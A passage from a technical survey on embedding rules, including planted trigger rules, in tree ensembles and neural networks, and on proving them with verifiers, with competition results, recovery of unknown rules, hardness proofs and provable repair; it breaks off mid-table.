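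With several rules, even a perfect score doesn't always mean that each rule fires on its whole premise region. Suppose one rule constrains only feature 2 and requires class 5, while another constrains only feature 7 and requires class 3. Some inputs satisfy both premises, but no classifier can assign both labels to the same input. Rules with random features and labels can easily conflict like this. Converted inputs seldom reveal the conflict, because conversion for one rule doesn't change the other rule's features, which would satisfy its premise only by chance.

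Huang and colleagues also tested whether the rules survive pruning, which removes branches that don't improve accuracy on a separate set of ordinary data and so might remove branches that serve only the rule. The firing rate stayed at 1.000 on all six datasets when the rules were embedded by node insertion. When they were embedded by retraining, it dropped to 0.886 on Sensorless, 0.948 on MNIST, 0.956 on Iris and 0.991 on Breast Cancer, and stayed at 1.000 on the other two.

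The position of the inserted nodes explains much of this difference. Tests just above an endpoint do nothing for ordinary data, so pruning can remove them without affecting predictions on that data. Removing tests higher up would also remove the useful branches below them. The evidence that the rules survive pruning is still experimental, because the path argument covers only the trees before pruning. Anyone who prunes a forest can check its paths again afterward.

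### Local robustness as an embedded rule

To test local robustness rules, Huang and colleagues chose 200 training inputs per dataset and drew many random inputs, such as 50,000, within an L∞ radius d of each. The table shows the average share of these random inputs that got the required label, and how node insertion affected ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | d | Original forest | Retraining | Node insertion | Accuracy before and after insertion |
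|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.6 | 0.956 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.954, 0.954 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.5 | 0.942 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.952, 0.947 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.05 | 0.919 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.961, 0.960 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.937 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.943, 0.942 |
| Sensorless | 0.01 | 0.928 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.990, 0.990 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.1 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.710, 0.694 |

Retraining can add only individual points, so the trees' decision boundary may still pass through the neighbourhood. Node insertion can cover the whole range of a feature, and its guarantee comes from these ranges, not from the random draws.

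The method handles one input at a time, so it isn't a practical way to make a model robust around all its training data. Huang and colleagues compared it with an algorithm that grows robust trees for the whole dataset. That algorithm scored 0.985 on Breast Cancer, 0.865 on Cod-RNA and 0.790 on the malware data. They left out the other datasets because the algorithm worked well only with two labels.

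### Recovering an unknown rule

So far, the person checking the forest knows the rule, but someone who only suspects a planted rule has to find it first. In principle, a solver for logical formulas can search for a single feature value that forces a label regardless of the other features, then for a pair of values, and so on. But the formula has to describe every joint path (a combination of one path from each tree), and a large forest has far too many of these.

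Huang and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

1. Find suspicious inputs, whose joint paths differ markedly from those of training examples with the same label.
2. Record the joint paths that the suspicious inputs take.
3. Search for altered training examples, with at most m features changed, that take one of these joint paths.
4. Report the set of changed values that occurs most often.

They tested this on 50 ordinary and 50 converted inputs per dataset, with m = 3. After node insertion, the procedure recovered every feature and value in all six premises, though it added an unnecessary feature for Cod-RNA and the malware data.

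It was less accurate after retraining. On Iris, it found only the petal width, and the recovered rule had a firing rate of 0.767. On the malware data, it returned values far from the planted ones, yet the recovered rule fired on every test input. This fits the result for the retrained Iris tree above, which had also learned something broader than the intended rule.

The test made the task easier than it would usually be in practice, because half of the inputs contained the planted pattern. A defender who has never seen a triggered input would have nothing to start from. Extraction was also slow. On MNIST, recovering a rule embedded by node insertion took 31,251 seconds, almost nine hours, while embedding one took about half an hour on average.

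### What the hardness theorem covers

Huang and colleagues prove that the search in step 3 is NP-complete, while their embedding algorithms run in polynomial time. They conclude that tree ensembles are much easier to attack than to defend.

The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition has a form like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For n conditions, the forest has one small tree per condition and n − 1 trees that always output False. It outputs True only if all n conditions hold, so finding an input on a joint path labelled True solves the 3-SAT problem.

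This construction treats all the forest's joint paths as suspicious. Each condition's tree has three paths to True, so n conditions give 3ⁿ combinations for the solver to search. The procedure in the experiments starts from a list with at most one joint path per suspicious input, so at most 100 in total.

Step 3 is easy when the joint paths are explicitly listed. A joint path is a set of feature ranges, so the minimum number of features one must change to make an input follow it is the number of features outside their ranges. A program can count these for every listed path and every training example in polynomial time. The theorem therefore applies to a search through unlisted joint paths and doesn't explain the long running times in these experiments.

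NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical planted rule is hard to find. A forest that encodes a hard 3-SAT problem may have little in common with one trained on real data.

### Forests designed for checking

Checking whether a forest obeys a known rule can also be hard, unless a majority of the trees obey it individually, as they do after node insertion. An arbitrary forest may obey the rule as a whole without such a majority. When the rule is local robustness, deciding whether the forest obeys it is NP-complete.

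*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) uses three trees to illustrate the difficulty. A feature has the value 11 and may change by up to 2. One tree gives the wrong label if the value falls to 10 or below, another if it rises above 12, and the third is always right in this range. The first two trees never fail on the same input, so the forest always gives the right label, but checking each tree separately would not reveal this.

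They solve this by training forests in which these interactions can't occur. In a "large-spread" ensemble, different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest permitted change. No permitted change to a feature can cross thresholds in two trees, so changes that make different trees fail never interfere. For each tree, a verifier finds the smallest change that makes it fail. It then combines the smallest changes that would together defeat a majority and checks whether their total size is within k. With N nodes and m trees, this takes time proportional to N + m log m.

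In a test on forests that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, the verifier checked a large-spread forest of 101 trees on all test images in 129 seconds. An existing verifier, SILVA, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and returned no answer for 190 images.

Restricting the forest moves some of the difficulty to training. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from an existing forest is NP-hard, and in the ordinary forests that Calzavara and colleagues examined, every pair of trees violated the condition. Their training algorithm therefore moves thresholds apart, which can fail or reduce accuracy. Ordinary and large-spread forests were both 99% accurate on the digits, but on the REWEMA malware dataset accuracy fell from 98% to 88% at the largest k.

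*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to boosted trees. For L∞ changes, a verifier can work in linear time by finding the most harmful reachable leaf in each tree separately and adding up their effects. Under L0, L1 or L2, the changes share one limit, so finding the worst combination resembles the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, and is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

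Experiments by Calzavara and colleagues also show that a hardness result can be a poor guide to how long it takes to verify a particular model. On 500 images of clothing, with the largest permitted L∞ change, the new verifier took 4 seconds on a large-spread model, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary one. But with the smallest change on MNIST, SILVA took 1 second and the new verifier took 13. They offer no clear explanation except that NP-hard problems can be easy in specific cases.

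Large-spread ensembles suit local robustness, where each feature changes only slightly. But the patch rule leaves 780 pixels free to take any value, and a free pixel can cross every threshold on it in every tree. Ruling out interference would require that no free pixel appear in more than one tree, a severe restriction on an image classifier. For premises this wide, it is more practical to make a majority of the trees satisfy the rule individually, as node insertion does.

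## Proving that a rule fires throughout a region

A neural network has no separate votes to check one at a time, so a verifier has to reason about all the neurons together. Current verifiers can do this for some networks with millions of weights, but their success depends at least as much on the width of the premise region as on the size of the network.

### The search for a counterexample

A verifier proves a rule by showing that the premise region R contains no counterexample, meaning that the lead g(x) of the rule's label over the others is positive everywhere in R. With ten labels, the verifier can split this into nine smaller problems, one for each competing label.

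Verifiers use a common file format that describes a counterexample rather than the rule itself, so they return "unsat" (unsatisfiable) when the rule holds and "sat" when they find an input that breaks it.

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. Let

g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x)

and let the rule be "x in [0, 1] implies g(x) > 0". A person can simplify g to 0.6 − |x − 0.5|, which is lowest at the two ends of the range, where it equals 0.1. So the rule holds. A verifier has to establish this from the weights, and in a real network no such simplification is available.

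### Going through the on-off cases

An exact method fixes each ReLU neuron as either on (its input z is at least 0) or off (z is at most 0). The network is then linear, so a linear program can find the lowest value of g under those conditions. The example has four such cases.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | g(x) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.5 to 1 | 1.1 − x | 0.1 |
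| off | on | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 + x | 0.1 |
| on | on | only 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| off | off | only 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lowest value is positive in every case, which proves the rule.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance are small, but each has 300 neurons, so nobody can check every case individually. Exact solvers try to rule out many cases at once.

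Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a logical search with arithmetic. They fix the modes of a few neurons, check whether any input is compatible with those modes, and backtrack if none is. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a verifier, NeuralSAT, that also records each impossible combination so it can skip every later case containing it. In the example, the inputs to the two neurons always sum to zero, so they can't both be positive. In a larger network, recording one such combination could eliminate a quarter of all cases.

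Integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the neuron's output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then minimizes g over all inputs and choices of a.

A neuron needs such a variable only if its input can be positive for some x in R and negative for others. These neurons are called unstable, and their number affects the difficulty of a proof more than the total number of neurons does. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore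 depends partly on how the network represents its function, and not just on whether the rule holds by a wide margin.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the NP-completeness result for local robustness to the paper on Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier. That paper used a reduction from 3-SAT, as Huang and colleagues did for tree ensembles.

A network can encode a 3-SAT problem using one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable and one neuron for each condition. For example, the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so for such inputs it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

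Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 could bring the first output to 1 without representing a true/false assignment, so a second output has to detect them. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the second output adds up one such expression per variable. The rule to verify is that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0. A counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a proof shows that no solution exists.

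Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is short and easy to check by running the network on it. But if NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, the shortest proof that a rule fires everywhere in the region can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

Verifiers can still succeed on particular problems despite the worst case. Their yearly competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems, half of which are solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers gave the right answer for all 100 networks in 2026.

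### Bounds and splitting

Before considering exact cases, most verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain g(x) for every x in R, though it may be wider than necessary. If the lower end of that range is above zero, the rule holds throughout R.

The simplest version passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. In the example, x lies in [0, 1], so x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and the first neuron's output lies in [0, 0.5]. The second neuron has the same range. Subtracting both from 0.6 gives

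g(x) ∈ [0.6 − 0.5 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0 − 0] = [−0.4, 0.6]

The true range is [0.1, 0.6]. The interval bound is correct, but its lower end of −0.4 neither proves the rule nor provides a counterexample. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, so it allows both to output 0.5 at once, although the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

Splitting the region restores some of that connection. For x in [0, 0.5], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a value in [0, 0.5], so the interval calculation now gives g(x) ∈ [0.1, 0.6]. The other half gives the same range by symmetry, which proves the rule on all of [0, 1].

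Where the verifier splits affects how much work it has to do. Splitting at 0.3 instead proves the rule on [0, 0.3], but on [0.3, 1] the lower bound is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the verifier has to split again.

In branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for a region and stops if they prove the rule there or if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. Bounds alone give a sound but incomplete method, which never certifies a false rule but may return "unknown". For ReLU networks, also splitting on the neurons makes the method complete in principle, because the problem becomes linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. In practice, the verifier may run out of time or memory long before then.

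Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. It is impractical as a general strategy for images, because halving the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers for image networks usually split on whether a neuron is on or off. In the example, both neurons switch at x = 0.5, so splitting on either one gives the same two halves as splitting the input there.

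### Why linear bounds are tighter

A better bound keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output satisfies

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line through the neuron's outputs at l and u. We also get this line from the integer program above if we let a take any value between 0 and 1.

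For both neurons in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper bounds are

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x and ReLU(0.5 − x) ≤ 0.5(1 − x)

When we add these, the terms in x cancel and the sum is at most 0.5. So g(x) ≥ 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which proves the rule without splitting. Intervals failed because they replaced each neuron with two numbers, leaving no terms in x to cancel.

The slope λ affects the other side of the range. Suppose a second rule required g(x) < 0.7. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives g(x) ≤ 1.1 − x, which reaches 1.1 at x = 0 and is too high to prove the rule. Equal slopes give g(x) ≤ 0.6, which proves it. CROWN picks the slopes by a fixed procedure, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient steps to tighten the bounds. The bounds are valid for any slopes in the permitted range, so a poor choice can only make them too loose to prove a true rule.

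A further extension, β-CROWN, includes the consequences of each split in the bound calculation, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every part. A GPU can then handle thousands of parts at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and has won the competition every year since 2021.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a baseline tool that never splits, gives some idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple tries an adversarial search for counterexamples, then linear bounds with adjusted slopes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap was tiny for malware classifiers (120 properties against 121) but much larger for ACAS Xu (54 against 139). SuperSimple proved nothing on two sets of image problems, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but this comparison is unfair to simple methods because the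 proposers had removed images that basic linear bounds could verify.

### What the tools can prove

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for a set of problems usually add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and failing to answer earns 0. The main track, called "regular", contains the problem sets that at least half of the participating teams voted for.

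In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems in this track, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%. By then the track had grown from 16 problem sets to 24, including some that only a few tools had attempted the year before, so the slightly lower share doesn't mean the tools got worse.

Vibecheck placed second in 2026, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. This suggests that strong verifiers now take much less effort to build than they used to, although Vibecheck relies on techniques that other teams had already published.

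The table shows the winner's results for six problem sets. "Solved" includes counterexamples, so a high share of solved problems doesn't mean that the rules usually held.

| Problem set | Weights in the network | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs and counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 139 and 47 |
| Collins (component life) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 | 45 and 17 |
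| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 and 662 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 127 and 33 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 | 139 and 38 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 and 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems are a good measure of progress because the networks and properties have stayed the same. The first checks of these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes per property, and three tools solved all 186 in 2026.

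The Collins set is the closest to embedded expert rules because it includes the "if-then" rules about sensor ranges discussed earlier. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026. For networks of this size, there is a reasonable chance of getting a definite answer about a rule stated as ranges.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner settled all 18 problems. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The two vision transformers in the 2025 competition had fewer than 80,000 weights each, but the winner solved only 125 of their 200 problems. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they contain other nonlinear functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

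Training a network to be verifiable doesn't remove the difficulty either. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained so that robustness proofs would succeed. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties, and for one network it ran out of time on 14% of that network's properties. That network classified 85% of test images correctly, but only 60% were both classified correctly and proven robust.

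### Wide premise regions

None of these results covers a region nearly as large as the patch rule's, which leaves 780 pixels completely free. As a rough illustration, suppose a neuron in the first layer has a weight of size 0.05 on every pixel. The width of the interval for its input is the sum, over all pixels, of the weight's size times the pixel's permitted range. Under the patch rule, the free pixels alone contribute 780 × 0.05 × 1 = 39. For local robustness with a radius of 1/255, the total is 784 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about 0.3.

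At a width of 0.3, many neurons stay on or off throughout the region. At a width of 39, almost every neuron is unstable, and the loose bounds carry over into the next layer. Linear bounds reduce this looseness but start from the same wide ranges.

The competition includes rules that cover a network's whole input space. In the cersyve set, a safety property has to hold for every state of a controlled system. Three tools solved all 12 of these problems in 2026, but the systems have only two to six state variables. Every input is also free in the networks built from 3-SAT problems, which have at most 100 inputs. The image problems only allow inputs near a given picture.

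Proving the patch rule over its whole premise region might still be possible for a network in which the patch overrides everything else. For an ordinary image classifier trained on patched digits, the attempt would probably fail even if no counterexample existed, and counterexamples among noisy images seem likely. These tools could more realistically verify a small neighbourhood of each converted digit, which covers many more inputs than the digit alone but leaves out most of the region.

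Proofs for text are similarly limited. The safeNLP proofs cover small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, but not the separate language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

### How far to trust a reported proof

A counterexample is easy to check, but users usually have to trust a verifier's report that none exists. The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. A right answer scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so reporting that a rule holds without proving it gains points on average if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

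Even a deliberate search for violations can miss many of them. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports that a rule holds if the outputs it has reached stay within the allowed range. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the 2025 safeNLP problems, which have only 30 input dimensions, the main scoring credited SobolBox with showing that 795 rules held. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems and found that only 433 rules held, so at least 362 of SobolBox's 795 answers were wrong.

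Tools designed to be sound have also made mistakes. The SoundnessBench problem set tests verifiers on properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false, but NeuralSAT reported proving 12 of them, and another verifier, CORA, reported proving 18. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the problem set, and its tool found all 50 counterexamples.

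The number of wrong answers in 2025 depended heavily on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples, because rounding can differ between machines. NeuralSAT had 5 wrong answers under one standard and 17 under the other. Under the main scoring, the verifier NNV earned points for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 CIFAR-100 problems, so both answers must have earned points on at least 19 problems. NNV's entry included a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

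In 2026, after a change in the checking rules, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers in the main track, α,β-CROWN had one, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often tools certified a false rule. A better remedy would be to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

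### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Verifying a network takes much more memory than running it, because the verifier also stores the coefficients of its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this memory between GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. All their experiments used two GPUs.

The first method divides the calculation itself across GPUs. It was tested on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has more than a billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU to 13.5 on each of two. The network is much larger than any in the competition, but the experiment measured memory use and didn't prove a property of a trained model.

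Dividing the calculation also weakened the bounds in deeper networks, because the method uses intervals for some of the hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. In the smallest MNIST network, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly. In a middle-sized one they moved by up to about 6, and in the deepest by almost 800. The bounds were still valid, but a lower bound that is hundreds of units too low is useless for proving that a label's lead is positive.

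The second method divides only the stored weights among GPUs and assembles each layer when it's needed. Its bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for wide networks when the verifier didn't split.

The memory savings disappeared when the verifier split the region. In one MNIST network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes because the verifier stores separate slopes for each part of the region. Dividing the weights therefore didn't reduce peak memory, which rose slightly from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used this method to prove a property of a large CIFAR-100 network, but it needed slightly more memory on each GPU than a single-GPU run did. More GPUs would help only if the slopes were divided too, which the researchers leave to future work.

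### Reading proven rules out of a network

So far, the rule has come first and the proof second. Verifiers can also work in the other direction, by starting from one input and finding a small set of features that is enough to guarantee its label. For an input x and a set of features G, the claim is

(x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in G, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i) ⇒ M(x)

This is a rule in the same form as before, with some features fixed and the others confined to a small range. Researchers call G an abductive explanation of the label. The full set of features is always an explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. An explanation is *minimal* if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A smaller explanation may still exist, since one minimal explanation might contain features 2 and 3 while another contains only feature 1.

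The obvious algorithm starts with all features fixed. It frees each one in turn, uses a verifier to check whether the label is still guaranteed, and fixes the feature again if it isn't. For an MNIST image this takes 784 verifier runs, one per pixel, and the result depends on the order in which features are tried. Features that pass the test separately may not be safe to free together. Suppose the label leads by 0.15 and changing either of two features can reduce the lead by up to 0.1. Freeing one leaves a lead of at least 0.05, but freeing both can change the label.

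*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) uses linear bounds to free many features at once. For each competing label, the bounds give the predicted label's guaranteed lead when nothing changes and the most that freeing each feature could reduce that lead. A group of features is safe to free if these reductions add up to less than the lead for every competing label.

Finding the largest such group is a version of the knapsack problem, so the method repeatedly picks the feature that uses the smallest share of the remaining room. In a single round, this shortcut was 9 to 13 times faster than an exact solver and left only 6 to 9 more features fixed on average. The method then recomputes the bounds while allowing only a limited number of further features to change, which tightens the bounds and often lets it free more features.

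The table compares FAME with an earlier method, VeriX+, on small networks for MNIST and for German traffic signs (GTSRB). Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the signs. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find one on a laptop-class processor. In the last column, VeriX+ starts from FAME's result and uses an exact verifier to remove features that aren't needed.

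| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

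FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The exact verifier then removed few features or none, so the loose bounds seem to have left few unnecessary features in the explanations for these networks. FAME also produced explanations for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, for which exact methods are too slow.

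These proofs show that a rule fires, but the rules are narrow. An explanation with 114 fixed pixels covers only images that match the original exactly in those pixels and differ by at most 0.05 in each of the others. No other handwritten digit is likely to meet both conditions.

For a planted patch, the natural test would be to fix the four patch pixels of a converted digit and check, in a single verifier run, whether they alone are an explanation. But if the network is already robust around that image, the label is certain even with no pixels fixed, so a positive result shows nothing about the patch. The averages in the table avoid this problem because they leave out such images. A larger ε makes the test more informative but the proof harder. When ε covers the full brightness range, the test checks the patch rule itself.

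### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A circuit is a part of a network that someone proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour, such as applying an embedded rule. To test the proposal, researchers keep the circuit's neurons, replace the outputs of all the others with fixed values, often zero, and compare the result with the full network. Agreement on a list of test inputs has the same weakness as a perfect score on converted inputs. A verifier can extend the comparison to a whole region by proving that

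|g_C(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ, for all x in R

where g_C is the lead that the circuit alone produces and δ is a tolerance. The verifier treats the circuit and the network as one large network and bounds the difference between their outputs. The competition's new file format, introduced in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks at once.

Such a proof of agreement doesn't by itself show that the rule fires. If the circuit's lead is also at least m throughout R, and m is larger than δ, then the full network's lead is at least m − δ and the rule fires. The hard part, bounding the full network, is still necessary because the proof of agreement requires it.

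In the worked example, whether a circuit matches the network depends on the exact claim being checked. Setting the first neuron to zero and keeping only the second gives the circuit g_C(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − x). On [0, 0.5], the circuit agrees with the network exactly because the first neuron is already off there. On [0, 1], their outputs differ by up to 0.5, but both are always positive, so they give the same label.

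If we required only the same label on [0, 1], we could remove both neurons, since the constant 0.6 is also positive. The same is true of any rule that fires throughout its premise region R, because a circuit that always outputs y* matches the network's label everywhere in R. An algorithm that searches for the smallest circuit could therefore return an empty one, with a valid proof that its labels match the network's. To learn anything about the mechanism, we have to compare the scores or include inputs outside R on which the rule shouldn't fire.

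The guarantee also depends on the values that replace the missing neurons. If we set the first neuron to 0.5 instead of zero, using its output at x = 1, the circuit's output is off by 0.5 at every point in [0, 0.5], and its label is wrong for every x below 0.4.

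## Building the guarantee into the network

A verifier can only check whether a finished network obeys a rule. If the network breaks the rule, or the verifier runs out of time, the user has no guarantee. The alternative is to build the model so that the rule must fire, and the simplest way to do this leaves the network unchanged.

### A wrapper that never misses

Suppose someone puts a few lines of ordinary code around the model M:

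W(x) = y* if x is in R, and M(x) otherwise

For the patch rule, the code compares four pixels with their bounds and returns 8 if all four are white enough. The rule then fires on every patched image, including visual noise. The wrapper is also strictly selective because M still classifies every other image, so ordinary accuracy can fall only on images that happen to satisfy the premise. Node insertion in trees works in much the same way, by adding an explicit test of the premise to the model.

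It is therefore easy to guarantee that a rule fires whenever a program can test its premise on the input. The benefit of putting the rule into the weights is less clear.

Building a rule into the network helps an attacker conceal it, and the attacker may not control the code around the model anyway. A model's owner has less obvious reasons to do so. One is that the rule may allow several outputs. If a rule only forbids the advice "clear of conflict", a wrapper still has to pick one of the four turns, and a network that never learned the rule may rank them badly. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2024) make this objection to "shields", which override a trained controller's unsafe decisions with a backup. They argue that performance often suffers because learning and enforcement are separate.

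Knowledge also tends to extend beyond its stated ranges. A doctor who associates a blood value above 7 with a disease would still treat 6.99 as some evidence of it. A wrapper changes the network's output only for inputs within the stated range, while a change to the weights may also affect the output for inputs just outside it.

A wrapper's most serious limitation is that some premises can't be written as a test on the input. Checking "if the picture shows a pedestrian" requires a detector, usually another network, and the wrapper is then only as reliable as the detector. The guaranteed methods below have the same limitation because they also need the premise region in mathematical form. Fact editing in language models handles premises about meaning, but without such a guarantee. The guaranteed methods therefore mostly apply where a wrapper would fire just as reliably. The reasons to use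 them instead are better choices among permitted outputs and useful effects on similar inputs.

### Separating the two jobs of a weight

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur start from a trained network that breaks a rule and look for the smallest weight change that makes the rule hold. Their example has a single input. Between 0 and 2, the network computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

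This equals −x up to x = 1 and −1 after that. The rule to enforce is

for all x in [0.5, 1.5]: −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4

The original network breaks it for every x above 0.8.

Repair is difficult because each weight affects both where a neuron switches on and how much it contributes afterwards. Doubling the input weight of the second neuron, ReLU(x − 1), gives ReLU(2x − 1), which is steeper but also switches on at 0.5 instead of 1. For a fixed input, the slope of the output with respect to a weight can therefore change abruptly, and repairing even one layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard.

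Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the network, which they call channels. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value channel computes the output using those on-off states. The copies start out identical, so the network initially behaves as before. The repair then changes the weights in one layer of the value channel. This cannot switch any neuron on or off, so the output at any fixed input is a linear function of the weight changes.

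In the example, the repair works as follows:

1. Split the premise region into pieces on which the network is linear, here [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5].
2. List the ends of the pieces, which are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The point 1 appears twice because each piece has its own formula there.
3. Express the output at each of these "key points" in terms of the weight changes. If the first neuron's value weight changes from 1 to 1 + d and the others stay the same, the outputs are −0.5 − 0.5d at 0.5, −1 − d at 1 and −1 − 1.5d at 1.5.
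4. Choose the smallest change that brings every output into range. The lower bound at 1 requires d to be at most −0.2, and the upper bound at 0.5 requires it to be at least −0.2. So d = −0.2, and the outputs become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

A straight line between two permitted values stays within the permitted range, so the rule now holds for every input in the interval. With more than one input variable, the pieces are polytopes (shapes with flat sides), and their corners replace the end points. A linear program finds the smallest change to the chosen layer, or proves that no change to that layer's value weights is enough.

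Minimising the change in the weights doesn't necessarily minimise the change in behaviour. Here the output at x = 2 moves from −1 to −0.6, which is more than it moves anywhere in [0.5, 1.5]. A repaired network can also jump at the border between two pieces, which an ordinary ReLU network can't do because it is continuous. In another of the paper's examples, which sets targets only at the points 0.5 and 1.5, the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1.

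### What repair at corners achieved

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on three networks. The table shows their largest repair of each network, made in the layer where the repair least reduced performance on other inputs. For the photograph and digit networks, this reduction is the drop in accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Network | Parameters | Repaired inputs | Effect on similar inputs | Loss elsewhere | Time |
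|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | 752 difficult images | not measured | 5.3 points | 8 min 28 s |
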